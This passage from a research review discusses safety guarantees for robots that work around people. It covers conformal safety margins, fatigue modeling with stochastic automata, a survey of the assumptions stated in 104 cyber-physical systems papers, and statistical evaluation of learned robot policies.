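If q is smaller than r, the smallest safe choice is (q + κr) / (1 + κ). For example, if the current margin r is 2 meters, the recordings support a margin q of 0.8 meters, and κ is 0.5, the new margin is 1.2 meters. The robot can't switch directly to 0.8 meters because it would drive differently with a margin that small, and pedestrians might react in ways the recordings don't show.

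The team tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90%. The margin started out cautious and shrank to about 0.78, and the method met its target throughout. When the researchers recalculated the margin each round but left out the allowance for people's reactions, almost none of the pedestrian's paths stayed within it in the early rounds. A second test, with one drone flying among five others, is less informative because the researchers had trained the other drones to avoid collisions. As a result, even the methods that ignored interaction had no collisions.

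This is direct progress on feedback loops, but the pedestrian is modeled by a formula that moves it away from the car and takes no account of earlier rounds, so it can't represent the employee who grows bolder over three months. The method also needs a value for κ, which is an assumption about people. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow designers to estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

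In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues adjust the safety margin to the current state of the interaction. In navigation experiments, their robot had fewer collisions and safety violations than the alternatives they compared it with. Adjusting the margin this way helps with changes within an encounter, but much less with changes over weeks.

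### When people differ

One model can describe every robot of a given type, but there is no typical human. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call even finding the right parameters to describe human variety "a seemingly impossible task". They ask whether one simple model is ever enough, how much personalization is worthwhile, how to model a person's ability, and how to account for background and expectations.

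The invented arm shows why the first two matter. Raising the assumed walking speed from 1.6 to 2.0 meters per second protects faster people, but the arm must then brake when a person is 1.125 meters away instead of 0.95. The area of floor in which a person's presence stops the arm grows by 40% for everyone, including people who never hurry.

Personal limits would avoid that problem. For someone who never exceeds 1.2 meters per second, braking at 0.725 meters is enough. But somebody has to measure her top speed, and the robot has to tell her apart from faster colleagues. If she recovers from a knee injury and starts walking at 1.5 meters per second, the arm begins braking 15 centimeters too late. The limit has to be based on her maximum speed, because an average can't guarantee that the robot avoids contact.

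A single model can be enough when the requirement is narrow. The article's example is driver-assistance systems, which track where drivers look and suggest a break if they stare or their eyes stop moving. Kress-Gazit and her coauthors call these universal signs of sleepiness, and imagine a similar general model that would detect distraction in any setting and trigger safety measures. A mistaken suggestion to take a break barely inconveniences a driver, but a factory robot that stopped whenever a coworker glanced sideways would soon become annoying.

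A statistical safety guarantee may not cover people who move differently from those in the calibration data. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) aims to keep the rate of dangerous failures below one in a million per hour, for a pre-defined workspace and distribution of human motion. Its predicted regions for the body also require new data to be exchangeable with the calibration data. If the calibration volunteers all walked without difficulty, the guarantee would not cover a colleague with a limp.

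### Fatigue, free will and learned behavior

Livia Lestingi and her colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano have done some of the most detailed formal modeling of how people differ. Their robots lead patients to waiting rooms, follow doctors and fetch medical kits. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021), the designer gives each person a fatigue profile based on age (young or elderly) and health (healthy or sick). *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how fatigue and recovery rates also vary randomly among people with the same profile.

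The models are stochastic hybrid automata, which represent each person as a state machine with states such as standing and walking. Equations within each state describe how fatigue continuously rises or falls, and moves between states are probabilistic. When the robot's controller tells a walking person to stop, they obey with a certain probability. They may also stop unprompted, depending on a simulated coin toss that represents free will.

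These models are too complicated to check exhaustively, so the team uses statistical model checking. The software simulates the mission several hundred times, counts how often it succeeds within a time limit and reports the success rate as a range, such as 95% plus or minus 5 points. This is an estimate rather than a proof that covers every case.

A model with only two human activities omits much of what people do, so Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi, in *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, introduced an algorithm that learns a better one from records of people's actions and fatigue. The algorithm processed 5,407 simulated missions, equivalent to three weeks of continuous operation, and produced a model with five times as many states, including running, carrying a load and sitting in an uncomfortable room. The team then compared both models'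 predictions with the observed success rates. All the predictions below have a margin of 5 points.

| Mission and time limit | Original model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and patient, 340 s (source of the training data) | 95.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Doctor and patient, 600 s | 95.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Doctor and patient, 580 s | 95.0% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Two doctors, two patients, 1,500 s | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
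| Two robots, one doctor gets the kit, 1,200 s | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| Two robots, the other doctor gets it, 1,200 s | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

The original model's predictions were too optimistic every time. People tired faster than predicted, and the robot's controller makes exhausted people rest, which delays the mission. In all five missions that supplied no training data, the observed rate was below the original model's range. It was within the learned model's range in two of them and less than a point outside it in the other three. Fatigue predictions improved for 11 of 14 people, and the other three were medical staff who barely tired.

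More realistic modeling gave better predictions, but they took longer to compute. Checking the mission with two doctors and two patients took 92 minutes instead of 32.

Automated avatars produced all the training data. In the test missions, a human operator controlled simulated people whose fatigue signals came from real physical trials. Three of the five missions used a real robot. The algorithm can evidently recover behavior that the original model lacked, but nobody has shown that it would learn the habits of actual patients.

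This work covers more of the article's questions than the backlog model. It represents fatigue during a mission, one part of a person's ability, and personalization by group. Learning happens between deployments, so the robot doesn't detect changes in someone's behavior as they occur. The learned model also doesn't describe how people's habits change in response to the robot over repeated missions.

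### Ability and expectations

Kress-Gazit and colleagues treat fatigue as only a small part of ability. A robot can help too much in teaching as well as in therapy, and one that helps too little can frustrate people until they give up. The right amount of help also depends on the task, so a single score for each person is not enough.

Expectations are even harder to formalize. People from different backgrounds may want a robot to be assertive or reserved, and may trust it less if it doesn't behave as they expect. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) adds a personal parameter, ρ, to a safety measure based on distance and speed, so that the measure also reflects how safe an individual feels. In its studies of a simulated rescue, predictable robot behavior made people feel safer, but people playing the casualty felt less safe after repeated exposure to the robot. Letting the robot come closer each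 time would make this worse.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds are insufficient because a robot can satisfy all its constraints and still come to seem unsafe as trust and social norms shift. Designers can adjust a parameter like ρ, but someone still has to find its value for each person and notice when that value changes.

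## How researchers have received the article

As of 30 April 2026, the 2021 article had 33 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, according to its page on the website of Ben-Gurion University, where coauthor Shelly Levy-Tzedek works. That is about seven citations a year, a modest number for an article in a magazine that reaches computer scientists in every field. The count doesn't separate attempts to answer one of the eleven questions from passing mentions of the article, and it may include citations by the coauthors themselves.

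Three papers that cite the article use it in different ways. None follows it as a method, which is unsurprising because the article offers questions rather than a procedure.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs cite the article as motivation in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. They list its three groups of challenges (specifications, adaptation and variability) as opportunities for formal synthesis, but don't assess how much progress anyone has made on them. Tumova is not independent of the article, since she attended the Dagstuhl seminar and has published with Jan Křetínský, one of the article's coauthors.

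*Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (Rosser, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) uses the article as a guide to techniques. Its literature review covers synthesis, verification, monitoring and testing in the same order as the article. The paper's system takes typed instructions for Astrobee, a free-flying robot, in a simulated International Space Station. It translates each instruction into LTL and tries to synthesize a controller with Slugs, the tool used for the delivery robot that tracked a worker's backlog.

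If no controller exists, the robot's map may lack a passage between two modules. The software adds possible passages one at a time until synthesis succeeds, then asks the person whether that passage exists. The robot carries out the plan if the person says yes; otherwise, the search continues.

This fits the article's call for explicit assumptions, because when synthesis fails, the system asks the astronaut about an assumption. But the assumptions concern the space station, and the system has no model of the astronaut, who might answer incorrectly. The researchers leave tasks that require understanding an astronaut's behavior to future work. None of the four researchers attended the seminar, but three had earlier published with Kress-Gazit.

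Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin are more independent, since none of them attended the seminar or helped write the article. They cite it once in their survey of assumptions, to support their definition of a guarantee as a falsifiable property, derived by analysis, of a deployed system.

*Plenty to FRET About* traces formal work on human-robot interaction to another source, early model checking of teams of astronauts and robots. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues report a noticeable increase in synthesis and probabilistic verification for autonomous robots in general. The 2021 article discusses both techniques, but nothing suggests that it caused the increase.

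### Assumptions in 104 papers

The survey by Li and colleagues covers cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls something physical, such as a robot or a car. It distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property that someone has established for a model. An operational guarantee, G, is a claim about the real system in its real surroundings. The assumptions, A, connect them:

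(the model satisfies Ĝ) ∧ (A holds) ⇒ (the deployed system satisfies G)

A result proved about a model also holds for the deployed system if the assumptions linking the two are true. PRISM's first result for BERT 2 was a guarantee about an abstract model that did not hold for the real robot, partly because the robot's grip sometimes slipped.

For the invented arm, A would have to cover the brakes, the sensors and any data engineers used to train or calibrate the system, as well as the person's speed.

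Researchers examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which checks or corrects a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, leaving out assumptions that nothing could falsify, such as that "the environment behaves reasonably". They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, assigning 637 labels in all.

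| What the assumption concerns | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model simplifies the system | 35.5% |
| Whether the model is accurate | 14.3% |
| Outside tools and prior data, such as simulators | 10.0% |
| The environment and other agents | 7.1% |
| The range of states in which the claim holds | 6.0% |
| Human behavior and faults or attacks, combined | about 1.9% |
| Everything else | about 25.2% |

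Explicit assumptions about human behavior were among the least common. Subtracting the published shares leaves a combined 1.9%, or about 12 of 637 labels.

That figure can't measure progress within HRI, because Li and colleagues excluded research on human-CPS interaction and so left out the papers most likely to state assumptions about people. They also acknowledge that the boundaries between some labels are ambiguous, so a pedestrian might count as part of the environment. The survey does suggest that engineers working on control and verification more generally seldom state what they assume about people, though many of the systems they study may operate with nobody nearby.

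The findings on sensing matter more for robots that work around people. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the labels, and perception assumptions accompanied safety guarantees less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance. BERT 2's mistakes about readiness show why such assumptions matter. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their sensors must achieve and show how the result changes when the sensors perform worse. The invented arm could tolerate an error of 2.5 centimeters in measuring the distance to a person, but a larger error could use up its whole margin.

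Few of the papers included guarantees of the graceful degradation that Kress-Gazit and her coauthors wanted. Only 4% of the labels for guarantees concerned resilience, which is a system's ability to recover from faults or keep working at a reduced level.

### Objections to the approach

The article seems to have drawn little direct debate. Published objections concern the wider approach, and some come from researchers who use formal methods.

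One objection is that people are too unpredictable for any useful guarantee. In Robohub's *Interview with Haimin Hu*, Hu, who combines game theory with robot learning, says it is almost impossible to answer how safe is safe enough when people might behave in arbitrary ways. He gives the example of a self-driving car that avoids hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, but might reach that rate only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move.

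Hu's answer is close to the article's position. He wants firm assurances under vetted operating conditions, as with bridges, power plants and elevators, and learning during operation so that safety maneuvers reduce performance less. The comparison with elevators is a little generous, because an elevator can enforce some of its conditions by not moving when it is overloaded, while a car can't stop cyclists from falling in front of it. The car has to detect the unusual event and respond safely, which may mean stopping and waiting, as Hu worries it will.

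Tumova and her coauthors similarly argue that strong guarantees in formal synthesis generally often depend on conservative formulations, strong assumptions, or a lot of computation, all of which limit real-world use. Planning to minimize regret, as in *Let's Collaborate*, partly addresses these limits, but it still needs a list of what the person might do.

Many robots now run on learned policies, which are programs that turn sensor readings into movements. Engineers train them on demonstrations or by trial and error. Synthesis and exhaustive verification need a model of the system, but Tumova and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings the available model is only approximate or there is none. They think the most promising approach is to combine these formal methods with learning, which copes with complex data but often lacks provable correctness and can become unreliable when conditions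 change.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, groups rules and formal methods as one of five families, and the other four rely on people or learned models. For scores that represent human preference, the survey lists methods based on people and on trained models, but no formal ones. It describes human verdicts as the closest to a task's purpose, but costly to obtain. Formal methods are therefore least developed for describing what people want from an interaction, the area where Kress-Gazit and coauthors most wanted to extend them.

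The best reply is that a specification can still be useful when nobody can model the controller, because monitoring and testing need only a record of what the robot and its surroundings did. Testing still can't replace a proof. *SPECOLA* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating robots against specifications, describes a benchmark called SafeVLA-Bench that expresses safety requirements in STL. Results on the benchmark showed a gap between how often learned policies complete a task and how often they do so safely. Other researchers use specifications in training. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) covers a method that trains a controller by imitation and uses counterexamples to correct it.

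### Kress-Gazit's work since 2021

Kress-Gazit has addressed learning herself in a talk called *Formal Methods for Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, which she gave at Toronto in October 2024, Princeton in March 2025 and Carnegie Mellon in March 2026. In the abstract, she asks what role formal methods "can, and should" play now that robots learn from data, and describes a synergy between these methods and learning.

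Some of Kress-Gazit's later work follows directly from the article. In 2024 she and Qian Meng released a paper on how robots can recover automatically when the assumptions behind their specifications fail. A 2022 paper on handovers, with Hoffman, Kshirsagar and Rahul Kumar Ravi, continued the earlier work on timing. Tumova and colleagues cite it as an approach that uses feedback from people instead of an explicit model of them. In *When and why will my robot fail?*, a 2023 workshop talk, Kress-Gazit described methods for estimating how likely a robot with imperfect sensors is to violate an STL specification and for producing examples of different failures.

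Her coauthor Henny Admoni has also pursued the subject. According to Digital Futures, a research center in Stockholm, Admoni planned to spend a residency at KTH, Tumova's university, using AI and formal methods to work on safety in unpredictable human-robot interactions.

The clearest change of approach is in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, by Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024). The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, treated learned policies as black boxes and measured their behavior without trying to prove anything about it. They still required explicit definitions of good behavior, as the article does, but they replaced proofs, which the article considers the most exhaustive techniques, with tests and statistics, which it considers the least.

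The researchers object to judging a robot by its success rate alone, especially when nobody has defined success. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two considered this a failure and the third a success. The researchers recommend writing detailed criteria beforehand, having someone else apply them, and recording the result of each part of a task. One pancake-making policy completed the whole task in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake every time. Almost all its failures came when it tried to pick the pancake up afterwards.

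They use STL to score behavior automatically. For a robot pushing a bowl, they wanted the gripper to stay clear of the table:

G (contact > 100 → height > 0.25)

The formula requires the gripper to be higher than 0.25 whenever the touch sensor reads above 100. A robot that misses the bowl also satisfies it, just as the guarantee A → φ is true when A is false. These runs got the highest scores, about 80, because the sensor read around 20 and could rise by 80 before the height mattered. Runs with contact scored near 0 because their scores depended on height. The researchers noticed the two groups and used them to identify the policy that missed most often. Ranking the policies by average score would probably have put that one first.

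The paper also returns to the article's concern with the quality of interaction. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues write that when robots work with people, "being 'correct' is not enough". They suggest measuring how smoothly a robot moves, because this may affect whether people accept it. In two successful runs of the same bowl-pushing policy, the robot took 4 seconds in one and 15 in the other, where it wavered above the bowl.

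Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded about equally often, in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, but failed differently. When the first failed, it usually didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second always picked up the bar, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar elsewhere. The researchers point out that users who knew about this difference might prefer one policy to the other, which is close to the article's question about which failures are worse. But nobody worked alongside the robots in these experiments, so the results can't show which failures or movements people would mind.

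The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. One pancake policy had no collisions in 18 runs. If the runs were independent and conditions stayed the same, the true collision rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After somebody reorganized the laboratory, the team ran it eight more times from the same arrangements, and it failed every time.
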